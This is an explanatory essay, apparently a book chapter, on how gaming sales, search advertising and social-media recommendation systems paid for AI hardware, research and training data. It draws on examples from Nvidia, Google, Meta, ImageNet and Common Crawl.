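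Fiscal 2023 was the first full year in which data-centre sales exceeded gaming sales, by $15.0 billion to $9.1 billion. A year earlier, gaming had led by $12.5 billion to $10.6 billion. The fall in gaming sales contributed almost as much to the change as the growth in data-centre sales. Very little of the change was due to ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it only two months before the fiscal year ended.

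The gap then grew enormously. In fiscal 2025 gaming brought in $11.4 billion, close to its record, while data centres brought in $115.2 billion. Data centre customers were also far more profitable. In the last quarter of that year Nvidia (2025) reported a gross margin of 73%, about twice the 35% that Huang remembered from CUDA's early days.

Nvidia stopped reporting gaming revenue separately in the quarter to April 2026, the first of fiscal 2027, when it merged gaming with professional graphics, cars and other products into a category called "Edge Computing" (Our World in Data, *NVIDIA's quarterly revenue by market segment*, 2026). The category's revenue gives only an upper limit on what gamers spend on Nvidia's products. In the quarter to October 2026 it was $8.2 billion, or 7% of Nvidia's revenue, and the rest came from data centres. Even if gamers had provided all $8.2 billion and the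 cards had cost nothing to make, that revenue would not have covered Nvidia's operating expenses of $9.2 billion for research and overheads.

### Gamers and the price of memory

AI buyers now affect what gamers pay, through the price of the memory chips in graphics cards. Memory prices have long mattered to Nvidia, whose margins rose in fiscal 2008 partly because memory had become cheaper. AI chips use a different kind of memory, called high-bandwidth memory, which stacks chips so that data can move faster. The same few companies make both kinds, largely from the same silicon wafers, and high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte.

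When data centres order more high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers have to give up making a larger amount of ordinary memory. New factories take years to build, so prices rise for everyone else in the meantime. Memory for home computers more than doubled in price in the last months of 2025. That December, Micron, one of the three largest memory manufacturers, announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to improve supply to larger customers in faster-growing markets.

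AI researchers once benefited from gamers' spending through the shared supply chain, at almost no cost to the gamers, because the researchers bought so few cards and any number of extra users could share a design. Now AI companies and gamers compete for the same memory chips, and AI companies can afford to pay more than most gamers.

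## Search and online advertising: prediction as a product, profit as a research budget

Unlike gamers, search companies had a use for machine learning from early on. Search advertisers pay when somebody clicks, so a company that predicts clicks better earns more from the same space on the page. Google therefore needed machine learning for its main business long before anyone was selling chatbots. That business was also profitable enough to fund research with little connection to advertising.

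### The auction

When someone types "running shoes" into Google, the company gathers the advertisements that match those words and holds an auction for the places near the results. Each advertiser has already entered a bid, the most it will pay for a click. Google combines the bid with a prediction of the ad's **click-through rate**, the share of showings that lead to a click:

*expected revenue per showing = bid × predicted click-through rate*

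The highest bid alone would be a poor guide to which ad to show, because an irrelevant ad earns nothing if everyone ignores it. Suppose two shoe shops compete for one ad slot. An older prediction model scores shop B's ad slightly too low, and a newer model corrects the error.

| | Bid per click | Predicted click-through rate | Expected revenue per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, both models | $2 | 5.0% | $100 |
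| Shop B, older model | $4 | 2.4% | $96 |
| Shop B, newer model | $4 | 2.6% | $104 |

A change of 0.2 percentage points is enough to make shop B the winner. If winners paid their full bids, Google's income would rise from $100 to $104 per thousand showings. Search auctions have usually charged the winner only enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. Under that rule, shop A would have paid $1.92 a click, or $96 per thousand showings, and shop B would pay about $3.85 a click, or $100 per thousand, so Google's income would still rise by about 4%.

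Most auctions aren't this close. If the newer model raised income by 4% in one auction out of 40 and made no difference to the rest, total income would rise by 0.1%. Google's advertising revenue was about $50 billion in 2013, so that improvement would have been worth $50 million that year, compared with $6 million in 2005 and $265 million in 2024. The engineers who build the model cost much the same in each case, so as the market grew, smaller and smaller improvements became worth paying for, which is an unusually direct form of demand pull.

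### Predicting billions of clicks

*Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) described the system Google used to predict clicks on search ads. It made many billions of predictions a day, each based on features such as the words in the query and in the ad. There were billions of possible features, but typically only a few hundred applied to any one showing of an ad.

The method, logistic regression, is a neural network cut down to a single layer. The computer adds up the weights of the features that are present and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

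*predicted probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))*

In training, a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. If the model predicts 0.03 and the user clicks, the prediction was 0.97 too low, and the weights involved go up. If the user does not click, it was only 0.03 too high, and the weights go down slightly. Each time an ad is shown, the result is a new training example that no one has to label.

The weight for a common word such as "shoes" has already been adjusted many times and should change only a little, while the weight for an obscure brand should still change quickly. McMahan's team therefore gave each weight its own step size, which shrinks as its past adjustments add up. They measured how often the model gave a higher click probability to an ad that nobody clicked than to one that somebody did. Separate step sizes cut this error by 11.2%, which would bring an error rate of 10% down to about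 8.9%. The team considered even a 1% reduction large.

Much of the other work went into saving memory, because Google kept copies of the model in many data centres. Storing each weight in 16 bits instead of 64 cut the memory used for weights by 75%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. In some models, half of the features appeared only once in billions of training examples, so leaving out features until they had appeared a few times also saved a lot of memory during training and barely changed the predictions.

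In a talk on the same work, McMahan and colleagues pointed out that being paid per click gives a search engine a reason to show only ads that people are likely to want. Payment per click also gave engineers an exact measure of success, which few other uses of machine learning had at the time. Companies besides Google also relied on click prediction, for example to sell banner ads through automatic bidding.

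Advertising was mainly paying for machine learning on a very large scale, though, not yet for deep learning. McMahan's team compared their training method to one Google Brain used for networks with many layers, but they kept to a single layer because it could handle more data. Some of the ideas also came from outside Google. In 2010, Google researchers published the use of a separate step size for each weight, and a group with members at Berkeley, IBM and Google published a very similar rule. Adam, which later became the standard training method for large neural networks, also adjusts the step size for each weight.

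### Computers built for search

A search engine has to copy and index billions of web pages, far more than one machine can hold. In the early 2000s Google did this with thousands of cheap computers, and at any given time some of them were breaking down. Its engineers wrote a file system that cut large files into pieces and kept three copies of each piece on different machines. They also wrote MapReduce, which let a programmer use thousands of computers without managing each one.

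Suppose a programmer wants to count the links to every page on the web. Each machine first reads its share of the pages and records where each link points. The system then sends all records for the same destination to one machine, which adds them up. If a machine fails, another repeats its part. Google rebuilt its search index with this software, so a product clearly paid for it. The company also published the designs, and engineers elsewhere wrote a free version, Hadoop, which became widely used.

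Google had these machines because of search, but they were also useful for language. In 2007 its translation researchers counted short sequences of words in about two trillion words of text and used the counts to choose the most natural wording for a translation. Few universities could have run such a calculation.

Google Brain began in 2011 as an exploratory project co-founded by Andrew Ng, who had trained networks on a gaming card at Stanford. The group built DistBelief, a system for training a neural network on many ordinary computers at once. Several copies of the network each learned from a different part of the data, sent their changes to a shared set of weights, and fetched the latest weights without waiting for the other copies. The network that learned to recognise cats on YouTube ran on DistBelief.

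Google's profits let it run the cat experiment even though there was no market for a cat detector. Within a year or so, Google was using deep networks for speech recognition on Android phones, so DistBelief was supporting a product as well. Google designed its successor, TensorFlow, for both research and products from the start. Programmers could describe a network once and run it on ordinary processors, graphics cards or phones. Google released TensorFlow for free in 2015, which made it easier to hire people who already knew the company's tools and let outsiders use software that advertising had largely paid for.

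Search also influenced Google's choice of hardware, and not always for the better. Google trained the cat network on 1,000 machines with ordinary processors because it had so many of them. In 2013, Ng's group at Stanford trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics cards.

### Voice search and the Tensor Processing Unit

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's engineers had been discussing special chips since 2006. They decided against building any because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity in the company's data centres, and "it's hard to improve on free". Search had given Google so much computing capacity that for seven years it had no strong reason to build a chip for neural networks.

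In 2013, Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would have to double its data centres to run the neural networks that recognised their speech. It therefore began a high-priority project to make a chip for inference that would do ten times as much work per dollar as a GPU. Its engineers designed, built and installed the chip, the **Tensor Processing Unit** (TPU), in 15 months.

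The centre of the chip is a grid of 256 × 256 multipliers, or 65,536 in all. The network's weights stay in the grid while the data move across it. Each multiplier passes its result directly to a neighbour, which saves the energy of storing numbers and fetching them again. Every multiplier does one multiplication and one addition 700 million times a second, which gives a maximum of 92 trillion operations a second. The numbers are only 8 bits long, which was usually enough to run a finished network, though training needed more precision.

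Product needs influenced almost every part of the TPU's design. GPUs work most efficiently on large batches, but someone who has just spoken to a phone will not wait while the computer collects other users' questions. Under these time limits, Nvidia's K80, a data-centre GPU of the same period, was only a little faster than an ordinary Intel processor. The TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than either. Google still bought GPUs for training, so it continued to use technology that gamers had helped to pay for.

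Jouppi and colleagues also listed what the chips were running in July 2016. Two types of network used for products such as search ranking and translation accounted for 90% of the work. Image networks accounted for another 5%, and one of them was part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. Google's profits made the AlphaGo research possible, and the program ran on a chip that Google had built for its products.

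The voice search figure was a projection, and Jouppi's team did not report whether usage ever reached it. Still, the case shows that expected demand can be enough to start a hardware project. Google had the cash to act on the forecast without asking anyone outside the company, which a start-up with the same forecast would have struggled to do.

### Translation and the transformer

Google Translate was free and carried little advertising, so revenue from other Google products had to pay for it. By 2016 it used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a summary as they go. A 30-word sentence takes 30 steps, and each must wait for the one before, which wastes a chip that can do thousands of multiplications at once. By the end of a long sentence, the summary may also have lost details from the beginning.

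In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the **transformer**, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models. It relies on **attention**, a calculation in which every word draws information directly from the others. To translate "The cup fell off the table and it broke" into German, a translator has to work out whether the cup or the table broke, because "it" should be *sie* for the cup and *er* for the table.

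The network makes three lists of numbers for each word: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "it" by the key for each word to get a score. It then turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses them to mix the values. If "cup" scored 2 and "table" scored 1, and we ignore the other words, the shares would be 73% and 27%. The new numbers for "it" would then come mostly from "cup". The calculation for a whole sentence is:

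*attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V*

Q, K and V are matrices holding the queries, keys and values of all the words, and d is the length of each query. Softmax turns the scores into shares, and dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. The formula is mostly matrix multiplication, so during training a GPU or TPU can work on every word in a sentence at once.

The transformer scored 28.4 on a standard test of English-to-German translation, more than two points above the previous best. The test compares output with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia GPUs, using sentence pairs from a public academic competition. A well-equipped university could have afforded that training, and attention had come from the University of Montreal in 2014, also for translation.

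Google's profits paid most of the transformer's inventors and let them try many designs, but the training run needed neither Google's private data nor an exceptional amount of computing. Other groups were working on the same difficulty with recurrent networks, so somebody would probably have found a similar design within a few years. There is a better case that commercial products steered the research. Translation, which was already a product, made long-range links between words important, and parallel chips favored a method that could process all the words together. In 2019, Google also added a transformer to search, its main product, to interpret queries.

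### How much advertising brought in

The full-year figures in the table below come from Google's annual reports. For 2026, the second-quarter advertising figure comes from the trade site PPC Land and the third-quarter figure from a Chinese news report, 财经网's *谷歌第三季度营收1275.8亿美元* (2026). *Alphabet reports Q3 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion* (Li, 2026) gives the totals for both quarters. Totals from 2015 onwards are for Alphabet, which became Google's parent company that year.

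| Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $6.07 billion | $6.14 billion | 99% |
| 2010 | $28.2 billion | $29.3 billion | 96% |
| 2015 | $67.4 billion | $75.0 billion | 90% |
| 2020 | $146.9 billion | $182.5 billion | 80% |
| 2024 | $264.6 billion | $350.0 billion | 76% |
| April–June 2026 | $81.6 billion | $119.8 billion | 68% |
| July–September 2026 | $82.0 billion | $127.6 billion | 64% |

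Advertising now brings in over 13 times as much in three months as it did in all of 2005. Its share of revenue has fallen because other businesses have grown faster, especially cloud computing, where Google rents out computers and AI models. Advertising revenue rose 11% from the same quarter of 2025, when it was $74.2 billion according to investingLive's *Alphabet posted better-than-expected Q3 earnings and revenue* (2025), while cloud revenue doubled.

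Google could not spend all of its advertising revenue on research. In 2024 it passed about $55 billion of it to partners, such as websites that carry its ads and phone makers that use its search engine. Alphabet spent $49.3 billion on research and development that year, up from $0.6 billion in 2005, but that includes the salaries of engineers who maintain ordinary products. Even after those costs, it made an operating profit of $112 billion. Research on the scale of the transformer cost far too little to show up in accounts of this size, so managers could approve it without expecting a return.

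### Whether search profits delayed chatbots

Money and technical knowledge were not enough to make Google the first company to sell a successful chatbot. Its researchers had built a chatbot called Meena by 2020 and a stronger one, LaMDA, by 2021, but the company let only a limited number of outsiders try LaMDA. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was based on the transformer. Google opened its competing product, Bard, to the public the following March.

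One explanation is that Google was protecting its advertising income. In the quarter before ChatGPT appeared, advertising brought in $54.5 billion of Alphabet's $69.1 billion revenue, or 79%, based on figures from RTTNews. A results page has room for several ads, while a chatbot gives one answer and may leave the user no reason to click anything. A chatbot's answers also cost more to produce. John Hennessy, Alphabet's chairman, told Reuters in February 2023 that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search.

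A new company has less to lose than Google from replacing searches with chatbot answers. For example, an ordinary search might earn 3 cents and cost 0.3 cents, while a chatbot's answer earns 1 cent and costs 3 cents. These figures are invented, apart from the tenfold difference in cost. A start-up loses 2 cents on every answer and may accept that to win customers. Google loses the same 2 cents, but if the answer replaces a search, it also gives up the search's 2.7 cents of profit, for a total loss of 4.7 cents. A company's reason to replace its old product therefore weakens as that product becomes more profitable.

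There are other explanations for the delay. Chatbots made things up, and people expected Google to be accurate. When a Bard advertisement included a false claim about a space telescope in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Meta had a strong AI laboratory and no search business to protect, yet the chatbot it released in August 2022 attracted little lasting interest, and that November it withdrew the public demonstration of a science model after three days of complaints about false answers. ChatGPT's popularity surprised even OpenAI, so Google may also have underestimated the demand.

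Google announced Bard less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the technology had been nearly ready and that managers had been holding it back. The speed doesn't show whether they were worried about income or reputation. Both concerns were stronger at Google than at a start-up, and both came partly from the success of search. Worry about advertising income probably delayed Google's chatbot, perhaps by a year or two, but the comparison with Meta makes it hard to treat that as the main cause.

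Other companies could move ahead while Google delayed, because Google had published the transformer. OpenAI used the design for its first GPT model in 2018. Advertisers had helped pay for research that a competitor turned into a product while Google hesitated.

More direct evidence of the conflict came in October 2026, when Google told investors that searches in AI Mode, its conversational version of search, earned less than ordinary ones for the time being. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the next day, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004. But Google had opened AI Mode to all its American users in May 2025, and it extended AI Mode's advertising to ten more countries in the week the shares fell. Lower income per search evidently did not stop Google from expanding AI Mode once competitors were offering the same thing.

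Google has since closed much of the gap with its competitors. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai called the launch of the Gemini 3 model a major milestone and reported that search revenue had grown 17% in the last quarter of 2025. By October 2026 the Gemini app had a billion users, and the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, according to figures Pichai gave investors and Xinhua reported. Advertising profits had paid Google's researchers and chip designers during the years it was behind, whereas a start-up that missed the same opportunity might have run out of money.

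Search advertising has also kept growing alongside chatbots. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 people clicked on 8% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price of a click rose 4%. Together these account for the 12% rise in search revenue. Year-over-year growth had been 17% in the previous quarter, however, and revenue was a little over $63 billion in both quarters. The slowdown could be an early sign that conversational answers are replacing more profitable searches, but one quarter isn't enough to tell.

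## Recommendation systems: ranking feeds and the machines bought to do it

People who open Instagram or YouTube usually haven't typed in what they want, as they would in a search engine, so the company has to guess from what they and millions of others have watched, liked or skipped. The software that makes the guess is a **recommendation system**, or recommender. Social media companies have a strong reason to improve it, because people who like what they see stay longer and see more ads. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, bought huge numbers of chips for its recommenders, and this helped it when it began training language models.

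### Matrix factorisation and the Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, then mainly a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It published about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,000 customers. These ratings covered just over 1% of the 8.5 billion possible pairs of customer and film.

The contest made **matrix factorisation** famous. This method gives every customer and every film an **embedding**, a list of numbers chosen so that similar things have similar lists. To predict a rating, the computer multiplies each number in the customer's list by the matching number in the film's list and adds up the results. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and one customer's is (2, 1).

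| Film | Embedding | Calculation | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space adventure | (2, 0.5) | 2 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Courtroom drama | (0.5, 2) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 | 3.0 |
| Slapstick comedy | (0.5, 0.5) | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 | 1.5 |

The computer starts with random values for these numbers and corrects them after each known rating. If the customer gave the courtroom drama 2 stars, the prediction was 1 star too high, so the computer changes each number in proportion to the one it was multiplied by. With a step size of 0.1, the film's embedding becomes (0.3, 1.9) and the customer's becomes (1.95, 0.8), which lowers the prediction to about 2.1. After many such corrections, films that appeal to the same people have similar embeddings.

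A team that combined hundreds of models won the Netflix Prize in 2009. Netflix never used the full combination, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. It did adopt two methods from an earlier stage of the contest: matrix factorisation and a small neural network that Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had adapted to film ratings. Thousands of teams had worked on the problem, and many of their members were students and academics paid by someone else, so Netflix got far more research than $1 million would normally buy.

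### Finding candidates, then ranking them

YouTube has too many videos to examine each one carefully for every viewer. If a model took a thousandth of a second per video, scoring a million of them would take nearly 17 minutes. In 2016, Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin described how YouTube divided the work between two neural networks. The first turned a viewer's recent videos and searches into an embedding and found videos with similar embeddings, which cut millions of candidates to a few hundred. The second ranked those using many more details.

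YouTube made a business decision to train its ranking network to predict how long people would watch, because ranking by clicks favoured videos with misleading titles. Suppose 10% of viewers click on one video and stop after 30 seconds, while 5% click on another and watch for four minutes. The first gets twice as many clicks, but it averages 3 seconds of viewing each time YouTube shows it, compared with 12 seconds for the second.

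Facebook used a similar sequence for its feed. A light model reduced thousands of posts to a much smaller set, and a heavier one picked the top few dozen, all within tens to hundreds of milliseconds (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2019, *The Architectural Implications of Facebook's DNN-based Personalized Recommendation*).

The same year, Facebook released the code for DLRM, a typical ranking model. Naumov, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Deep Learning Recommendation Model for Personalization and Recommendation Systems*, and designed it partly as a benchmark for hardware. DLRM passes ordinary numbers, such as a user's age, through a few layers of a neural network. It looks up categories, such as the pages a user follows, in **embedding tables**, which have one row of numbers for each possible value. It then multiplies the resulting embeddings in pairs, much as in matrix factorisation,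 and feeds the products to more layers, which output the probability of a click. DLRM's tables therefore hold many numbers for each value, rather than the single weight that Google's single-layer click predictor had stored for each feature.

### How much computing recommendation used

Recommendation took up most of Facebook's AI computing in these years. Gupta's team found that it used about 79% of the processor time spent on AI inference in the company's data centres. *Deep Learning Training in Facebook Data Centers* (Naumov, Kim and colleagues, 2020) puts its share of training demand at more than 50%. Some of the remaining work also supported recommendation, because models for understanding pictures and text supplied information for it as well as for detecting objectionable posts (*Deep Learning Inference in Facebook Data Centers*, 2018).

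Recent accounts give no figures for the split. Converge Digest's *Meta Expands MTIA Custom AI Chip Roadmap* still calls ranking and recommendation the dominant computing workload across Meta's services. But on Meta's July 2026 earnings call (Meta, 2026), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that "a substantial amount" of computing went towards training models to be a leading AI lab. Recommendation's share of training has probably fallen a good deal since 2020, though the amount of computing it uses is still growing. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of GPUs training its main ad-ranking model, according to Marketing Dive. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta also trains recommenders on tens of thousands of GPUs made by AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

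### The GPUs ordered for Reels

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview from April 2024, Zuckerberg said Meta bought more GPUs than it needed because of Reels, the short-video feed it built to compete with TikTok. Facebook and Instagram had mostly ranked posts from accounts a user followed, which gave them thousands of candidates. Reels also recommended videos from strangers, which raised the number to hundreds of millions. Meta did not have enough GPUs to catch up with TikTok as fast as Zuckerberg wanted, so he decided to order twice as many as Reels and the other feeds needed.

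Zuckerberg expected the spare chips to be useful for training some kind of large model, probably for recommending content, but he did not claim to have foreseen chatbots. He said the decision "came from being behind."

Meta's statements at the time fit this account fairly well. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, the company told investors that AI capacity accounted for substantially all of its planned growth in capital spending for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter the next day. But Meta did not mention a doubled order, and Zuckerberg gave his account after the decision had succeeded.

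The extra chips also came too late to explain how Meta got into language models. Meta trained its first two generations of Llama models, both released in 2023, on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. It used the newer H100s, which the interviewer had asked about, for Llama 3. *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) reports that Meta built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each for that generation and planned to own 350,000 by the end of 2024, of which the two clusters would have made up about 14%. According to Zuckerberg, Meta used much of its other computing to train models for its feeds and to run inference for its billions of users.

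Advertising to feed users therefore paid for much of the GPU fleet that Meta later also used for its language models. Llama 3 probably did not depend on this earlier purchase, because Meta had $114 billion of advertising revenue in 2022 and could have ordered the chips after seeing ChatGPT. But H100s were scarce in 2023, so ordering late might have delayed Meta by many months.

Meta's apps also affected what its language models learned. Zuckerberg said the company had not made coding a priority for Llama 2 because few people would ask coding questions in WhatsApp. It then found that training on code made models reason better about other subjects, and it trained Llama 3 on much more code. By setting priorities according to what it expected users to ask, Meta had neglected training that would have improved its product for them.

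### PyTorch

Facebook's profits also helped pay for **PyTorch**, the software that most AI researchers now use to build and train neural networks. It came from a research laboratory that Facebook founded in 2013. Zuckerberg told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the company did not think of the laboratory as a product. The laboratory used Torch, a program that a Swiss research institute first released in 2002, but Torch required an unpopular programming language. In 2016 Adam Paszke, a student intern, began working with Soumith Chintala and others at Facebook on a version for Python, which most researchers already knew. Facebook released it in January 2017.

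At that time, programmers using Google's TensorFlow had to describe the whole network before running any of it. PyTorch carried out each step immediately and kept a record, then worked backwards through the record to find how each weight should change. Researchers could stop a program halfway and look at the numbers, which made mistakes easier to find. Chainer, from a Japanese company, and a program from Harvard already worked this way.

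Recommendation systems had little to do with PyTorch's creation, but they gave Facebook a reason to keep improving it. Facebook had used a separate program, Caffe2, for its products. In 2018 it merged Caffe2 with PyTorch so that a model could move from research into an app without being rewritten. OpenAI made PyTorch its standard software in January 2020. Without Facebook, researchers would probably have used TensorFlow or Chainer and lost some time and convenience.

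Improvements made for recommenders still reach language models through PyTorch. Zhang's team tuned PyTorch for AMD's GPUs because Meta wanted to train recommenders on them. On a small language model, the changes cut the time spent in one set of GPU programs by 3.4%. Meta has published its improvements for anyone to use and has also trained large language models on more than 2,000 of the AMD chips.

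### Large tables, little arithmetic

The spillover is weaker in hardware design, because a traditional recommender and a language model put different demands on a machine. A single embedding table can hold tens of millions of rows, each with hundreds of numbers. A table with 20 million rows of 128 four-byte numbers takes up about 10 gigabytes, and a model may have dozens of tables. Yet to rank a post, the computer reads only a few rows and adds them together. It reads four bytes for each addition, which matches the 0.25 operations per byte that Gupta and colleagues give for this step. The layers of an image-recognition network did 141 operations per byte.

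Training a language model involves much more arithmetic for each number in memory. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a computer that processes 1,000 tokens together does 1,000 operations per byte. The ratio is much lower when a finished model writes an answer for one user, because it produces one token at a time.

The largest recommender that Zhang and colleagues tested had 3.6 trillion parameters, most of them in embedding tables, and Meta trained it on 128 GPUs. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which had only 405 billion parameters, on about 16,000. Meta also trains many separate recommenders for different parts of its apps, and 99% of the training jobs use 128 GPUs or fewer. A company could run many of these jobs without building a cluster that could train a leading language model.

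Facebook designed a machine called Zion around these needs. It combined eight ordinary processors, with about 2 terabytes of memory for the tables, and eight accelerators. The accelerators had a tenth as much memory but could do about 20 times as much arithmetic. A language model would have had little use for most of the processors' memory. Zion did help other AI developers in one way. Facebook had introduced a standard module for attaching accelerators, and Naumov and colleagues report that Nvidia, AMD and Intel all adopted it.

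Meta (2023) found that GPUs were not always the most efficient choice for its recommendation systems, so it designed its own family of chips, MTIA, to run these systems. If Meta had done this ten years earlier, it might have bought far fewer GPUs and had fewer to spare for Llama.

### Recommenders adopt the transformer

Since 2024 recommenders have become more like language models. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that older recommenders improved little with more computing power. The Meta team replaced thousands of hand-designed features with a single sequence of what each user saw and did, such as "cooking video, liked, football video, skipped". Their model predicts the next item in the sequence, much as a language model predicts the next word.

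The model is based on the transformer but calculates attention differently. Because softmax keeps only each score's share of the total, someone who has watched two cooking videos and two football videos can look the same as someone who has watched 200 of each. A recommender needs to measure how strong an interest is, so the new design omits softmax. On artificial test data, the right item was among the model's top ten predictions 8.9% of the time, compared with 6.2% for the same model with softmax. The model also had to handle billions of items that change constantly, whereas a language model typically has a fixed list of around 100,000 tokens.

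The largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved results by 12.4% in online tests, which compare users who get the new system with users who get the old one. More important for hardware, model quality rose predictably as Zhai's team increased the training computation a thousandfold, to about the scale of GPT-3. This gave Meta the same reason as a language model developer to buy more computing power.

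Later gains have mostly been smaller. In Zhang's tests, increasing the number of attention layers in a feed-ranking model from 8 to 20 reduced its prediction error by 0.11%. Gains of this size normally take Meta's engineers months. Meta's largest single improvement to Reels ranking on Instagram raised the number of visits by 0.15%.

The figures for advertising are more striking. In March, Meta (2026) reported that an ad-ranking model comparable in scale to a large language model had increased conversions, such as purchases, by 3% among the Instagram users it was aimed at. In July the company credited a group of new models with raising ad clicks on Facebook by 8.3% and conversions by 15.7%. These are Meta's own figures, and it presented the July ones to investors, so they may reflect its most successful launches.

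Most of these systems use the transformer's design but are not language models. Digiday's *‘Not a big part of the work’* reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said in March 2026 that large language models were "not a big part of the work in core ranking and recommendations". That had begun to change by July, when Li told investors that Meta was using language models to help choose ads. Meta was also using them to identify the topic and tone of every public post in Instagram's main feed and Reels, so a new video can now reach interested viewers before anyone has liked it. Meta's recommenders helped pay for its language models.

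### Meta's advertising revenue

Better recommendations can increase advertising revenue because people who stay longer see more ads and advertisers pay more for ads that lead to sales. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta showed 10% more ads than a year earlier, and the average price rose 14%. Together these increases account for nearly all of the 26% growth in its advertising revenue, though changes in the wider economy also affect ad prices. By late 2025, Reels alone was bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*.

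The annual figures in the table below come from the company's annual reports, the second-quarter figures from its July earnings call, and the third-quarter figures from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

| Period | Advertising revenue | Total revenue | Advertising's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $17.1 billion | $17.9 billion | 95% |
| 2020 | $84.2 billion | $86.0 billion | 98% |
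| 2024 | $160.6 billion | $164.5 billion | 98% |
| April–June 2026 | $59.4 billion | $60.8 billion | 98% |
| July–September 2026 | $63.1 billion | $64.6 billion | 98% |

Alphabet has a large cloud business to help pay for its AI, but Meta still depends almost entirely on advertising. Meta's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, or 55% of its advertising revenue. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that this was nearly double the figure a year earlier. Operating profit fell 37% even though revenue grew (Meta, 2026). Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from $784 million in the second quarter to below zero in the third. By then Meta was also relying on outside money. It had $83.7 billion of debt at the end of June, and in July it announced a joint venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a data centre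 in Texas.

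## Training data as a by-product of online services

Advertising in search results and feeds paid for chips and engineers, and for keeping billions of posts, photographs and videos online. AI developers copied much of this material, along with pages from shops, newspapers and hobby sites. The material cost them very little because other people had already paid to make it or had made it for fun.

Suppose a hotel pays a translator $200 to put its booking page into German, expecting German guests to bring in more than that. The English and German pages together can also be used to train translation software. A researcher can download both for a fraction of a cent, and the hotel loses nothing. In 2013, researchers collected such training data on a large scale by extracting matching sentences from a public copy of the web. Much of their text apparently came from hotel booking sites, according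 to *Financing Common Crawl*, a blog post about the organisation that made the copy.

Language models need far more text than anyone could afford to commission. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI collected about 410 billion tokens of web text, or roughly 300 billion words. At a hypothetical 5 cents a word, commissioning that much text would have cost $15 billion, compared with the $1 billion Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019.

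### ImageNet

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how Fei-Fei Li's group gathered its pictures. The researchers took nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning and has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and typed them into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a thousand pictures per query, so the researchers added related words and searched again in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This gave them over 10,000 candidates per category, but typically only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

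People had taken these photographs for their own reasons, and companies such as Flickr, which alone held more than 3 billion, stored them as part of their business. Search companies had indexed them to attract visitors and sell advertising. But the group had to buy the labels. It paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each candidate image belonged in the category.

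Some categories needed more votes than others. If two workers said a picture showed a cat and nobody disagreed, they had a 97% chance of being right. For a Burmese cat the chance was only 83%, so the system collected more votes until the probability was high enough. In a check of 80 categories, 99.7% of the accepted pictures were correct. By 2009 the group had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. The US National Science Foundation, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Yahoo had given its members research grants.

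Free labels existed, but they were less useful. In an online game called ESP, pairs of players labelled millions of pictures by trying to type the same word. Players in a hurry tend to type "bird" rather than the species, and the game's makers released only 60,000 of the pictures.

ImageNet was about 100 times larger than the standard academic collections of the time. AlexNet was trained on the part used in the annual contest, which covered 1,000 categories. ImageNet's creators could hardly have built it on university grants without photographs that were already online. Advertising and photo-sharing therefore made ImageNet affordable, but academics decided to build it, and public money paid for some of the labelling.

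### Common Crawl

GPT-3's web text came from Common Crawl, a small charity that has been copying web pages since 2008 and giving the copies away. By 2024, its archive held more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes), according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024).

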